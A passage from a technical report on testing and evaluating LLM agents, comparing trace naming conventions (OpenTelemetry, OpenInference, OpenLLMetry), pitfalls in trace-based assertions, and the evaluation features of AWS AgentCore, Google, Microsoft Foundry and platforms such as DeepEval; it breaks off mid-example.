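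By default, traces omit much of the content that a test needs. OpenTelemetry gives each attribute a requirement level, and the lowest, "Opt-In", means that a library records the attribute only if the developer asks for it. The standing instructions, the messages sent to the model, the model's replies and the tool definitions are all Opt-In because they can be long or contain personal data. The replies include the model's tool requests and their arguments, so with default settings a trace may show that the update tool ran but not which number the model gave it to store.

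The privacy concern is much weaker in a test, where the customers are usually imaginary. Developers can turn on content recording only for tests, but then the trace of a production failure won't contain the model's response, which makes the failure harder to turn into a test.

Another setting can change the names themselves. OpenTelemetry asks libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier to keep their old names unless the developer sets the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. The same agent can therefore produce traces that use different names on two machines, and a test that passes on a developer's laptop may fail on the build server because the variable isn't set there.

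### The same turn in OpenInference

OpenInference is an open specification maintained by Arize, the company behind Phoenix. According to AWS, it is widely used with Phoenix and with two frameworks for building LLM applications, LlamaIndex and Haystack. It covers much the same information as OpenTelemetry's conventions but uses different names.

| What the trace records | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
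|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `openinference.span.kind` |
| The agent's turn | `invoke_agent` | `AGENT` |
| A model call | `chat` | `LLM` |
| A tool call | `execute_tool` | `TOOL` |
| The tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `tool.name` |
| The tool's arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `input.value` |
| The tool's result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `output.value` |
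| Messages sent to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, a single structured list | `llm.input_messages.0.message.content` and so on, one attribute for each part of each message |

OpenInference's *Semantic Conventions* requires a span kind, and Arize's *Span Kinds* lists twelve of them. Some, such as `GUARDRAIL` for a safety check, have no direct equivalent among OpenTelemetry's operations.

Renaming the attributes doesn't always make an OpenInference trace equivalent to an OpenTelemetry one. OpenInference describes an `AGENT` span as "a reasoning step in an autonomous agent", whereas OpenTelemetry's `invoke_agent` covers the whole invocation. A test that counts a conversation's turns by counting these spans could get different results under the two schemes.

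The flattened messages are also awkward to search. In an OpenInference trace, the name of the first tool that the model requested is in this attribute:

```
llm.output_messages.0.message.tool_calls.0.tool_call.function.name
```

The second zero is the position of the tool request in the message. If the model requests a documentation search and the customer update together, the update may be at position 1, and a test that checks only position 0 will miss it.

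OpenInference records content more readily. It describes attributes as the "primary payload" of a trace, carrying the prompt, the response and the tool arguments. According to Arize's documentation, its automatic instrumentation sets the attributes common to all spans by default. Developers and anyone else with access are therefore more likely to find the new phone number in an OpenInference trace.

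Traceloop's OpenLLMetry is a third widely used set of instrumentation libraries. Some of its traces classify spans with `traceloop.span.kind`, whose values include `workflow`, `llm` and `tool`. OpenLLMetry began adopting OpenTelemetry's names in early 2026, but older versions and unconverted libraries still produce the old names.

Two Amazon tools use different names for the conversation ID. Kohl and colleagues' toolkit groups turns by `ai.conversation.id`, and AgentCore groups them by `session.id`. OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.conversation.id`.

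### Assertions that find nothing

Suppose a developer writes this check for a trace that uses OpenTelemetry's names:

```python
updates = [s for s in spans
           if s.attributes.get("gen_ai.tool.name") == "update_customer"]
assert len(updates) == 1
```

If the team switches to OpenInference, the list will be empty and the test will fail even though the agent updated the record. This wastes some time, but at least the developer finds out. A check that something did *not* happen is more dangerous:

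```python
deletions = [s for s in spans
             if s.attributes.get("gen_ai.tool.name") == "delete_customer"]
assert not deletions
```

This test passes on any trace that uses other names, including one in which the agent deleted the customer. A loop that checks the arguments of every matching tool call has the same weakness, because it checks nothing when no calls match.

If the software that compares trajectories can't find any tool calls, recall will be 0 even for an agent that made every expected call. In the conference talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that dashboards have the same problem, with mismatched names producing zeros but no error message.

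The simplest way to keep a test from passing just because the trace is empty is to check the trace's contents first. Before asserting that the agent deleted nothing, the test can assert that the trace contains one agent span and the expected tool calls. This is easy with a scripted model, because the author knows exactly how many tool calls the script contains.

### How closely libraries follow the conventions

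Groves compared libraries advertised as producing OpenTelemetry data and found that many depart from the conventions in ways a developer might not expect. The last column gives the likely effect on a test.

| Library | What Groves found | Likely effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Spring AI | Correct names, but every value is text | `tokens == 42` fails because the value is `"42"` |
| OpenLIT | Tool calls are attributes of the parent span | A search for tool spans finds none |
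| AgentOps | Messages use numbered attributes, not the structured list | A check on `gen_ai.input.messages` finds nothing |
| OpenInference | Converts OpenTelemetry's names into its own | Assertions that worked before the library was added stop matching |
| OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries | Follow version 1.37 only if the developer sets the environment variable | Old names appear by default |

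Even small differences in values can break an exact comparison. OpenLIT records Google's Gemini as `gemini`, for instance, where the conventions require `gcp.gemini`.

Several frameworks that Groves rated highly, including Pydantic AI, Microsoft Agent Framework and Amazon's Strands Agents, now produce such traces without a separate library. If a library is added anyway, it and the framework may both record the same operation, and an assertion that the update tool ran exactly once would then fail on a correct run.

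The ranking is the opinion of one engineer, Groves, from May 2026, when some of the libraries were partway through changing their attribute names. Its main advice, to look at the raw spans before trusting a claim of compatibility, should stay useful for longer. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can check attributes against the official list. A team could run it on one sample trace after each upgrade, before running any tests that depend on the attribute names.

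### Amazon's three roles

Amazon's AgentCore Evaluations has to score traces from many frameworks, so it can't assume a single set of names. AWS describes how it reduces them to a common form:

1. It collects the spans that have the same `session.id` and treats each trace as one turn.
2. It reads the name of the library that produced each span and uses this to decide which scheme to apply.
3. It gives each relevant span one of three roles: invoking the agent, calling the model or running a tool.
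4. It takes the user's prompt and the final reply from the first role, the message history and the model's reply from the second, and the tool's name, inputs and result from the third.

From then on, the same graders can score any agent. The service handles some irregular traces too. If a span has no `gen_ai.operation.name`, which is common in some LlamaIndex traces, the service checks `traceloop.span.kind` instead. It also reads both the older and newer forms of OpenInference's `output.value`.

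The mapping still depends on some easily missed conditions. A library that AWS doesn't list by name must use a name beginning with `opentelemetry.instrumentation.` or `openinference.instrumentation.`. If a company names its library `mycompany.agent.tracing`, the service ignores the library's spans even if they follow the conventions. A LlamaIndex agent of the wrong type produces no top-level span, so the service can't reconstruct the turn. In some older configurations, the message content is in a separate log, so an evaluation that reads only the spans receives empty messages.

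According to AWS, the most common problem is unsent spans. Tracing software usually holds spans in memory and sends them in batches, but AgentCore can suspend a program as soon as it returns its answer, before the last batch is sent. The developer has to send the remaining data explicitly, then wait 90 to 150 seconds for it to be ready to score. In all these cases, the evaluation fails even if the agent worked perfectly.

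Three roles are enough to judge what an agent did for the user. They are less suitable for structural testing because the service ignores spans for memory, document retrieval, safety checks and orchestration. AWS presents this as an advantage, since the service can also ignore any new kind of span. But a developer who wants to check that the agent read the right customer's memory needs the memory span, and has to query the original trace to get it.

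### Converting the names earlier

A team can also convert the names before the data reaches any evaluation tool. In May 2026, Datadog's newsletter reported a new component for the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives traces and passes them on. The component converts names from OpenInference and OpenLLMetry into OpenTelemetry's. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents a more general method in which developers write their own rules for renaming attributes.

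Such conversion helps with traces from deployed agents, but not with a typical pytest test, which reads spans directly from the agent's process before they could reach the Collector. For these tests, a small function that looks up the tool's name under each known attribute is more practical. If every test calls that function, only the function needs updating when the attribute names change.

The schemes may eventually merge. Arize has offered to donate its OpenInference instrumentation code, which supports frameworks such as LangChain in four programming languages, to OpenTelemetry. The offer excludes OpenInference's naming scheme, so OpenTelemetry's names would remain the official ones. But in the abstract of an October 2026 talk, Villela and Nissen (2026) still described the field as "fragmented right now", with different schemes using incompatible names to solve the same problems.

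### What a trace may leave out

A trace can follow the conventions exactly and still lack something a test needs. The table compares some common needs with OpenTelemetry's conventions.

| A test may need | What the conventions offer | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory at the start | Operations for reading and writing memory | Whatever the agent didn't read |
| The version of the prompt | A version for the whole agent; the text of the standing instructions, if recorded | A separate version for the prompt |
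| The version of each tool | The tools' definitions, if recorded | A version for the code behind each definition |
| Links between agents | Nested spans and a shared conversation identifier | Whether a user or another agent made the request |
| The reason the loop ended | The reason each model response ended; an error type if the operation failed | Whether the harness reached its limit on loops |

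Two runs with identical requests can differ if one starts with a note in memory from an earlier conversation. A trace of memory operations shows which notes the agent read, but a developer can't rebuild the full starting state from it, so the test has to set up the memory itself.

Version numbers help developers work out why a test that passed yesterday fails today. If traces contain the full instructions and tool definitions, developers can compare them between runs, but recording either is opt-in, and neither shows a change in a tool's code. AAIF recommends a compact "context receipt" for each run, with the versions of the prompt and the tool catalogue, the tools available, and the identifiers of any documents included in the prompt. For each tool call, it also suggests recording the tool's version, the number of retries and whether the call had side effects.

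The last row of the table affects the scripted test of the agent's loop limit. The attribute `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` records why the model stopped generating text. If the limit is ten, it will show that all ten responses ended normally with a tool request. None of the attributes listed for an agent invocation records that the harness then stopped the loop. The test can check that there were ten model calls, but a crash after the tenth could leave a similar trace. To distinguish a crash from a stop at the limit, the developer can add an attribute for the final status. AAIF suggests the values completed, failed, canceled, timed out, partial and blocked.

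### Losing track of a sub-agent

In a trace, links between agents tend to break when one program sends a request to another. The calling program has to send its trace and current span identifiers with the request. If it doesn't, the receiving program starts a new trace, and a test that examines only the first trace won't find the second program's work.

Fabio Massimo Ercoli of Red Hat ran into this in April 2026 while building an agent for internal IT requests. The agent used Llama Stack, a server that runs models and calls tools. Versions 0.2 and 0.3 recorded their own work but did not pass the trace identifiers to MCP servers, so the developers had to add them to each request by hand. They also couldn't find a library that recorded the MCP servers' work the way they needed, so they wrote their own code that used names such as `mcp.tool.name` and `mcp.tool.param.` followed by the argument's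 name. These names are clear, but a test written for OpenTelemetry's or OpenInference's names wouldn't find them.

MCP has since made this easier. AAIF says the 28 July 2026 version of the protocol standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. If the client and server both support these fields, one trace can follow a tool call from the agent through the MCP server to any service the server calls.

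Even a complete trace can be hard to interpret. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the Drupal website software, describes spans that store the links between calls as undocumented prefixes on tags. Every dashboard and debugging tool has to work out the grouping for itself, and one change introduced a prefix that none of them could read. It proposes using OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier instead.

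That identifier groups the calls but doesn't show who made them. A separate proposal to OpenTelemetry would add an attribute that marks each invocation as direct or delegated by another agent. A test could then check that the customer's request reached the main agent first and that the main agent then called a specialist.

### One test in three formats

A shared convention for traces would make it easier to find the update tool's span, but it wouldn't make it easier to move a test from one testing tool to another, because the phone-number test is written differently in Kohl and colleagues' toolkit, Amazon's AgentCore and Red Hat's behavioral testing.

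| | Generative AI Toolkit | AgentCore Evaluations | Red Hat's golden queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the test is | Python code | Reference values passed to the service with a recorded session | An entry in a text file |
| Expected tool calls | Each tool, with its input if required | An expected trajectory | A set of tool names |
| Expected reply | A check in code | An expected response | Words that the reply should contain |
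| Other conditions | Any Python assertion | A list of "assertions" | Limits on response time, leaks of personal data and so on |
| Scripted model responses | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated runs | The developer's own loop | The developer's own loop | Eight by default, with a minimum success rate |

In the toolkit, the central check takes one statement:

```python
Expect(traces).tool_invocations.to_include("update_customer") \
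    .with_input({"id": "C-77", "phone": "555 0142"})
```

A golden query would list `get_customer` and `update_customer` and perhaps require "0142" in the reply. The conversion loses the arguments, so an agent that stored 555 0124 and told the customer 555 0142 would pass. Converting in the other direction requires adding the arguments that the toolkit's check needs, because the text file doesn't contain them.

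The toolkit and AgentCore also use the word "assertion" differently. In the toolkit, an assertion is a check in code. In AgentCore, developers can insert assertions into the instructions of an LLM judge, which decides whether they hold. A team that moved its assertions from the toolkit to an LLM judge in AgentCore would replace a deterministic test with one that depends on a model's judgement, even if the requirements stayed the same.

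### What the tools could share

OpenTelemetry's conventions describe what happened in a run, but a test case also has to specify what should happen and what the test should replace. Some existing formats could cover parts of this.

**Expected trajectories.** Google Cloud's expected trajectories are lists of tool names and inputs, which would be a reasonable core for a portable format. The format would also need fields for whether order matters, whether extra calls are allowed and how arguments are compared, because the same run can pass on one match measure and fail on another. The argument comparison could then count "Munich" and "München" as the same city.

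**Scripted responses.** The schema for `gen_ai.output.messages` describes a model's reply, including its tool requests, in a provider-independent format. A developer could convert a reply from a trace into a script for a stand-in model. But the reply in the trace may be incomplete, because the conventions allow libraries to filter or shorten messages. The harness also has to parse the provider's own format, so a bug triggered by a malformed response may not recur with a tidied copy. Recordings of the network traffic, such as Docker's cassettes, preserve more of these details but work with only one provider's interface.

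**Mocked tools.** An MCP tool has a machine-readable definition of its inputs, so a test could replace the whole MCP server with a stand-in that offers the same tools, and any agent that supports MCP could use it. The test's author still has to specify what the stand-in returns for a particular customer and whether a second lookup reflects an earlier update, because the definition doesn't include this behaviour.

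**Verdicts.** Since version 1.38, OpenTelemetry's conventions have included an event named `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds a grader's score and explanation. Groves credits Pydantic AI's developers with the extensions behind it. The event lets one tool grade a run and another display the grade, but as Wang points out, OpenTelemetry doesn't perform the evaluation. A score of 0.8 from one judge may not mean the same as 0.8 from a judge with a different rubric. For repeated runs, a reader also needs to know how many runs were made, how many succeeded and what success rate the developer required, because "passed" could otherwise mean seven successes out of eight or 180 out of 200.

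**Test results and coverage.** Structural tests have an advantage here because they are ordinary software tests. Pytest can save its results as JUnit XML, which most build servers read, and coverage.py can export the XML format of Cobertura, an older coverage tool for Java. Both treat an agent like any other program, so they don't separate LLM-dependent code from the rest. A team that wants figures like those Xiong and colleagues reported has to do that analysis itself.

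ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, an international standard for test documentation, describes what a test case record should contain, such as preconditions, inputs and expected results. This is a useful checklist for the phone-number test, whose preconditions include the old number in the database and an empty memory. The standard doesn't specify a file format, so two teams can both follow it and still be unable to run each other's tests.

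Agent Voyager comes closer to a portable test. Port of Context, the group developing it, describes it as an open specification for observing agents. According to AAIF, it represents a run as a series of events, using the existing CloudEvents format for event data and OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls and costs. The aim is to run the same task with different agent frameworks and compare what the agents do. AAIF mentions the project for visibility, calling it "one open effort among several", but does not adopt it as a standard. Even if the project succeeds, it would mainly help with comparing live runs. A scripted test would still need an agreed way to replace the model.

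## What the cloud providers' tools offer

Neither Amazon's nor Google's evaluation service appears to have a way to replace the model, so a scripted test has to run somewhere else. But both can now compare an agent's recorded steps with fixed expectations, which is more than the survey reported. The table answers the four questions for each product. "None found" means no such feature turned up in the provider's documentation.

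| Product | Replace the model | Run one component alone | Exact checks on recorded steps | Report code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Evaluations | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations | None found | None found | Yes | None found |
| Google Cloud's agent evaluation | None found | None found | Yes | None found |
| Microsoft Foundry | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, as of late 2025 | Unclear |

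### Two Amazon products with similar names

The survey named Amazon Bedrock Evaluations, and its conclusion about that product still holds. The tool grades answers to a list of prompts. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, an exam-preparation article, an entry in the tool's dataset has a prompt and a reference answer but no field for a tool call. A developer could use it to grade the sentence confirming a new phone number, but couldn't specify that `update_customer` should run.

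AgentCore Evaluations is a separate service, built for agents. AWS announced a preview on 2 December 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). The survey probably leaves it out because its web references were accessed 18 days earlier. AWS made the service generally available on 31 March 2026. By then, developers could also supply expected answers and write their own checks in code, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026).

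### Sessions, traces and tool calls

AgentCore scores agents at three levels: the session (a whole conversation), the trace (one exchange within it), and the individual tool call. AWS advertises 13 built-in evaluators, but its *Build reliable AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* lists 14 in a table. One checks whether the session met the user's goals, 11 score individual replies for qualities such as correctness and conciseness, and two score tool calls. Most of the list is therefore acceptance-level evaluation graded by an LLM.

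AWS has since added two tool-level evaluators for skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads when it needs them. One evaluates whether the agent loaded a suitable skill, and the other how fully it followed the skill's instructions. AWS's *Skill evaluators* explains that some frameworks don't record which skills were available, so the first evaluator has to work without that list. Its scores may not be comparable between frameworks as a result.

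Scoring each level separately helps locate a fault. If the phone-number agent makes both tool calls correctly but tells the customer the wrong number, its tool scores should be high and its correctness score low. The scores also depend on one another. AWS points out that a score for a tool's parameters means little if the agent chose the wrong tool.

Agents can vary a great deal between identical runs, as the expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* showed. AWS's advice is therefore doubtful when it attributes inconsistent scores for similar interactions mainly to the evaluation's configuration. A developer can find the cause by scoring one recorded trace several times. If the scores differ, the judge is inconsistent. If they agree but fresh runs of the agent score differently, the agent's behaviour is varying.

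### One tool call, from request to score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the agent was right to call `update_customer`. Following AWS's *Getting started with on-demand evaluation*, the evaluation would go like this:

1. The developer sends "My new phone number is 555 0142" to the deployed agent, along with a session identifier. The agent runs with its real model and tools.
2. A few minutes later, the agent's spans are available in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.
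3. The developer's code, or AWS's toolkit, downloads the spans for that session. It sends them to AgentCore with the name of an evaluator, here `Builtin.ToolSelectionAccuracy`, and can also specify which spans to score.
4. AgentCore fills in the prompt for an LLM judge. AWS's *Create evaluator* lists what a tool-level judge can receive: the available tools and their descriptions, the call itself, and the conversation up to that point, including earlier tool calls.
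5. The judge gives its reasoning and then a score.
6. AgentCore returns a separate result for each tool call, so this request produces one for the lookup and one for the update.

The result for the update might look like this, with invented values and some fields left out:

```json
{
  "evaluatorId": "Builtin.ToolSelectionAccuracy",
  "context": {"spanContext": {
    "sessionId": "s-81", "traceId": "t-1", "spanId": "sp-4"}},
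  "value": 1.0,
  "label": "Yes",
  "explanation": "The customer gave a new number and the agent had found the record."
}
```

The "Yes" comes from the evaluator of the same name in Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source framework. The judge there scores each call 1 or 0. If AgentCore uses the same scale, an average score is the share of calls that scored 1.

An agent that stored 555 0124 could still score 1.0 here because it chose the right tool. The other tool-level evaluator is supposed to catch the wrong number. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* describes it as measuring how accurately the agent extracts parameters from the user's queries. That description fits the phone number well, but not the customer identifier, which came from the lookup tool.

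A release pipeline that relies on these scores has to check how many it received. AWS limits each request to ten results and by default returns the last ten, so in a session with 15 tool calls, the first five go unscored unless the developer asks for them. Individual judgements can also fail, for example when the judge model times out, and the response then mixes scores and errors. A pipeline that averages only the scores it receives could approve a release after just a few of the agent's tool calls have been graded.

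### Three kinds of expected answer

The judge in this example has no correct answer to compare with. A developer who knows the correct behaviour can supply it as "ground truth". In the format that AWS's *Dataset evaluations* describes, the phone-number test might be:

```json
{
  "scenario_id": "change-phone",
  "turns": [{
    "input": "My new phone number is 555 0142.",
    "expected_response": "Your phone number is now 555 0142."
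  }],
  "expected_trajectory": ["get_customer", "update_customer"],
  "assertions": ["The agent stored 555 0142 as the customer's number"]
}
```

AWS provides software that sends each input to the agent, waits three minutes by default for the spans to arrive, and then requests the scores. The three kinds of ground truth go to different evaluators, which differ in how well they catch a wrong number in the database.

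| Ground truth | How AgentCore uses it | Would it catch a wrong stored number? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected response | A judge compares it with the agent's reply | Only if the reply also contains the wrong number |
| Expected trajectory | Compared with the tools called, using exact, in-order or any-order matching | No |
| Assertions | A judge decides whether the session satisfies them | Probably, if the judge checks the arguments carefully |

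The trajectory match misses the error because an expected trajectory contains only tool names, as AWS's *evaluate* shows. A developer can also supply ground truth that the chosen evaluator doesn't use. AgentCore lists the ignored fields in its response, and a test should check that list. Otherwise, a score could come back even though the evaluator never compared the trajectory.

AgentCore can score both tests prepared in advance and a sample of live conversations. AWS allows evaluators that need ground truth only on the prepared tests, because nobody has written down the right answers for live conversations.

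### Checks written in code

The exact check that the phone-number test needs is possible with a code-based evaluator. The developer writes a function and runs it on Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code. AgentCore sends it the recorded spans, and the function returns a label and, optionally, a score and an explanation. In the notation of AWS's *Custom code-based evaluator*, the check could be:

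```python
@code_based_evaluator()
def stored_new_number(input: EvaluatorInput) -> EvaluatorOutput:
    updates = [s["attributes"] for s in input.session_spans
               if s.get("attributes", {}).get("gen_ai.tool.name")
               == "update_customer"]
    ok = (len(updates) == 1 and "555 0142" in
          str(updates[0].get("gen_ai.tool.call.arguments")))
    return EvaluatorOutput(value=float(ok), label="Pass" if ok else "Fail")
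```

The check uses no judge, so the same spans always produce the same result. It is very close to Kohl and colleagues' own phone-number test, which also runs the real model and then checks the tool calls. If their test counts as structural, AgentCore now supports structural testing too, and the survey's conclusion about Amazon is out of date. The survey is still right about tests that need a fixed model response.

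Code-based evaluators can also give wrong results when a trace uses attribute names they don't expect. AWS's example checks whether the agent's reply is valid JSON and looks for the reply in `gen_ai.completion`, but OpenTelemetry's current conventions put it in `gen_ai.output.messages`. On a trace that follows those conventions, the example would find nothing and return "Fail" even if the reply was valid JSON.

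In long sessions, AWS may truncate the list of spans if the data exceeds 6 MB. A check that the agent never called `delete_customer` could then wrongly pass because the span recording the call is missing.

AWS's *Build custom code-based evaluators in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four evaluators for an agent that advises financial brokers:

- One checks that each tool's response has the expected form, such as a ticker symbol and a price for stock data.
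- Another compares the share prices in the agent's replies with an outside source and allows a difference of 2%.
- A third checks the order of the tool calls. The agent must identify the broker, then use the broker's profile, and only then fetch market data and news.
- The last searches the replies for personal data. A bank account number fails the session outright, while too many names or email addresses only lower the score.

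The first of these comes closest to testing a component, since it can show that a tool returned malformed data. But it covers only the responses to requests the model happened to make.

The price check can give different results for the same session, although AWS argues for deterministic code partly because it is repeatable. The check fetches the reference price during the evaluation, so a price quoted correctly in Monday's session could fail on Thursday if the share price has moved by more than 2%. Saving the reference price with the session would fix this.

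AWS also recommends keeping a library of past sessions and running the evaluators on them as a regression test. This helps test a new evaluator, because the developer already knows which sessions went wrong. But, as with AgentAssay's stored traces, it can't reveal a regression in a new version of the agent.

### A fall from 0.91 to 0.3

*AWS re:Invent 2025* is Kazuya's automatic transcript of a talk in which AWS staff showed how tool-level scores can expose a fault. Their example is a travel company, possibly invented, whose agent has tools for flights, climate data, web searches and budget calculations. Customers gave a destination, a length of stay and a budget, which was all the budget calculator needed, but the agent searched the web instead of using it and replied with generic blog posts.

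Response times and error rates looked normal throughout, because every web search succeeded. In the speakers' account, the company took four weeks to notice the problem and another three to diagnose and fix it. They then showed what AgentCore would have reported from a 2% sample of the traffic:

| Evaluator | Normal score | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 0.91 | 0.3 |
| Tool parameters | 0.9 | About the same |
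| Helpfulness | 0.8 | About 15% lower |

The pattern makes the fault much easier to locate. The agent could still fill in a tool's parameters from the requests, but it was choosing the wrong tool. The judge's explanations named the tool the agent should have used. A final-answer score alone would have shown only the modest fall in helpfulness.

The company's staff couldn't tell from the scores why the agent's choices had changed. They worked it out by reading several traces and connecting them with a recent prompt edit, which had added a request for comprehensive information and removed the guidance on choosing tools. A new model version or a badly worded tool description could have produced the same three scores. The staff restored the guidance and added some examples, and the scores recovered within days. The recovery supports their diagnosis, but because they made both changes at once,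 it doesn't show whether the examples were necessary.

If the harness had accidentally left the budget calculator out of the model's prompt, the tool-selection score might not have dropped. The trace's list of available tools could have lacked the calculator too, in which case the judge would have compared the web search only with the remaining tools and might well have approved it. An integration test of the harness could catch this by asserting that the request to the model includes the calculator's definition.

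A fall this large is also easy to detect. If each score is a yes or a no, the formula used earlier for comparing two agents gives about seven scored calls before the change and seven after. With 2% sampling, that is about 350 tool calls on each side. Detecting a fall from 0.91 to 0.86 would take about 630 scored calls, or nearly 32,000 tool calls, on each side. The talk gives no sample sizes for its figures.

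In November 2026, AWS added a feature called Insights that tries to identify the cause of a score. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it groups related failures in live traffic and generates root causes and suggested fixes. The root causes are hypotheses, and to confirm one, a developer would have to change only the suspected cause and send the same requests again.

In the same talk, an AWS scientist demonstrated how to use these scores to improve an agent. The scientist ran a travel agent on a set of questions, used a model to summarise the judge's criticisms, rewrote the agent's instructions to address them, and ran the same questions again. The scores rose, but scores from such a test can easily overstate the improvement, because the new instructions were written in response to the same questions. A fair test would use new ones. AWS recommends running each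 question at least ten times.

### Where AgentCore stops

AWS lists "component validation" among the advantages of on-demand evaluation. In practice, this is step-level scoring of one component's spans after the whole agent has run, rather than unit testing.

AgentCore offers simulation, which is still in preview. AWS's *Simulation* lists only one type, in which a language model plays a user with a personality and a goal. Unlike a scripted model, the simulated user makes the conversation less predictable, so it is better for finding unexpected behavior than for reproducing it. AWS doesn't accept expected trajectories for these conversations because nobody knows in advance how they will go.

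Another new feature creates test scenarios from recorded sessions, which makes it easier to turn a customer's complaint into a test. AWS describes running these scenarios against a deployed agent rather than replaying the model's recorded responses, so the original failure may not recur.

A developer can get around these limits with some work. AWS's dataset software reaches the agent through a function the developer supplies, which can call anything, including a local copy of the agent with a scripted model. The developer can also replace the part that collects spans from CloudWatch and set the three-minute wait to zero. AgentCore would then be grading a structural test. But the developer would still have to write the scripted model, and pytest could grade a check as simple as the phone number without AWS.

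AWS's documentation doesn't appear to describe a coverage feature either. Since AgentCore works from spans, it could in principle report which tools a set of tests used, as Bhardwaj's software does. But spans don't show which branches of the harness ran.

These limits matter most when developers use AgentCore to decide whether to accept a change. AWS's *Automated agent evaluation with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and GitHub Actions* describes a pipeline that deploys the agent, sends it test prompts and blocks the change if the scores drop. This is a sensible final check for a new prompt or model, but a scripted test should come first when the change is to the code that parses tool requests.

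### Google's evaluation service

Google now documents agent evaluation under the name Agent Platform. Its trajectory measures are exact calculations, so the answer to the third question is yes. Google introduced them in early 2025, so the survey could have taken them into account. It may have classed grading the steps of a complete run as acceptance-level evaluation.

Google's expected trajectories include the tools' inputs, so a developer can check, without writing comparison code, that the update tool received 555 0142. In AgentCore, the same check requires a code-based evaluator.

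Google Cloud can also generate the test cases, in a two-stage process described in *Simulate agent behavior*. First, a model reads the agent's instructions and tool definitions and writes scenarios, each with an opening message and a hidden plan for the user. For example, the user might start booking a flight and then change their mind. Then another model plays the user while the agent responds, and the service records the model's inputs and replies and the tool calls.

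This saves a lot of writing, but the scenarios can miss whatever the agent's instructions miss. If the developer forgot to tell the BMW agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing a phone number, a model working from those instructions may not write a scenario about an impostor. Developers can edit the scenarios and add their own, ideally starting with requirements the instructions leave out.

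The simulation doesn't control the agent's surroundings. In Google Cloud's example, the developer describes the setting in a sentence or two, including which cities have available flights. The description helps the model write plausible scenarios, but nothing in the example makes the `find_flights` tool return those flights. The tools are ordinary Python functions, so a developer could replace `find_flights` with one that returns a fixed list, as in BMW's firewall test.

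Google requires the developer to save a version of the agent before running a simulation. A version is an unchangeable copy of the agent's configuration, including its instructions, tools and choice of model. Traces often omit this information. If a test passes on one version and fails on the next, the developer can compare the two.

Google's documentation of the service doesn't appear to describe any way to script those responses, run a tool without the agent, or measure code coverage. So the survey's conclusion still holds for Google on three of the four questions. ADK, Google's open-source framework, is a separate product.

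### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft renamed the product in the survey, Azure AI Foundry, to Microsoft Foundry in November 2025. Its evaluators at the time divided tool use more finely than Amazon's. Separate evaluators judged whether the agent selected the right tools, gave them the right inputs and used the results properly, and another checked whether the calls succeeded. In the phone number example, these evaluators could distinguish an agent that sent the wrong digits from one that sent the right digits but misread the tool's reply.

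Another evaluator, for "task navigation efficiency", compared the agent's actions with an expected sequence, using the same three kinds of match as Google and Amazon. So Microsoft also offered an exact check on recorded steps at about the time of the survey. All these evaluators graded actions that the agent had already taken, and none could run the update tool in isolation or make the model return a malformed request. The list of evaluators dates from late 2025, so the wider platform may since have gained a scripted model or a coverage report.

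## What the commercial evaluation platforms offer

Kohl and colleagues treated Opik as an exception among the commercial products because it had unit tests based on pytest. By then, developers could also run tests inside pytest with DeepEval, Langfuse and LangSmith. Some of these tests call the real model and grade its answer, while others run a single function without a model, and pytest reports both the same way.

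The table lists answers to the four questions for the survey's six products and for Promptfoo, a testing tool not in the survey. "In pytest" means that the developer writes an ordinary pytest function and the product only records or grades the result.

| Product | Replace the model | Run one component alone | Exact checks on recorded steps | Report code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEval | None found | In pytest | Partly | None found |
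| Langfuse | None found | In pytest | Through Promptfoo | None found |
| LangSmith | By replaying recorded responses | In pytest | None found | None found |
| Opik | None found | In pytest, at the time of the survey | None found | None found |
| Promptfoo | None found | None found | Yes | None found |
| Phoenix | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Weave (Weights & Biases) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

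### Open-source code and hosted services

The survey described the commercial products as "not (completely) open source" and free only in limited versions. For several of them, that description fits their hosted services better than their testing code. Confident AI's *DeepEval*, for example, is an open-source Python package. The company also runs a hosted platform that stores datasets, results and traces, but the tests work without it. According to DeepEval's *Unit Testing in CI/CD*, a developer needs only a key for the model that acts as judge.

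Comet offers Opik in an open-source version and a free cloud version. Comet's *Introducing Opik Test Suites* says both include Opik's newest testing features. Companies can also run Langfuse on their own servers. Developers can run tests with LangSmith, LangChain's platform, without sending the results to it. In all these cases, the team still pays for calls to the agent's model and the judge.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents. Developers use Promptfoo to compare models from competing providers, so one of those providers will own the tool. That ownership matters more for grades from an LLM judge than for exact checks on tool calls, which leave little room for favouritism.

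### A unit test that calls two models

In DeepEval's notation, a test of the phone-number agent might look like this:

```python
dataset = EvaluationDataset(goldens=[
    Golden(input="My new phone number is 555 0142.")])

@pytest.mark.parametrize("golden", dataset.goldens)
def test_change_phone(golden):
    service_assistant(golden.input)
    assert_test(golden=golden,
                metrics=[TaskCompletionMetric(threshold=0.7)])
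```

A "golden" is a stored input, sometimes with an expected answer. When the developer runs the file:

1. Pytest passes the golden to the test function.
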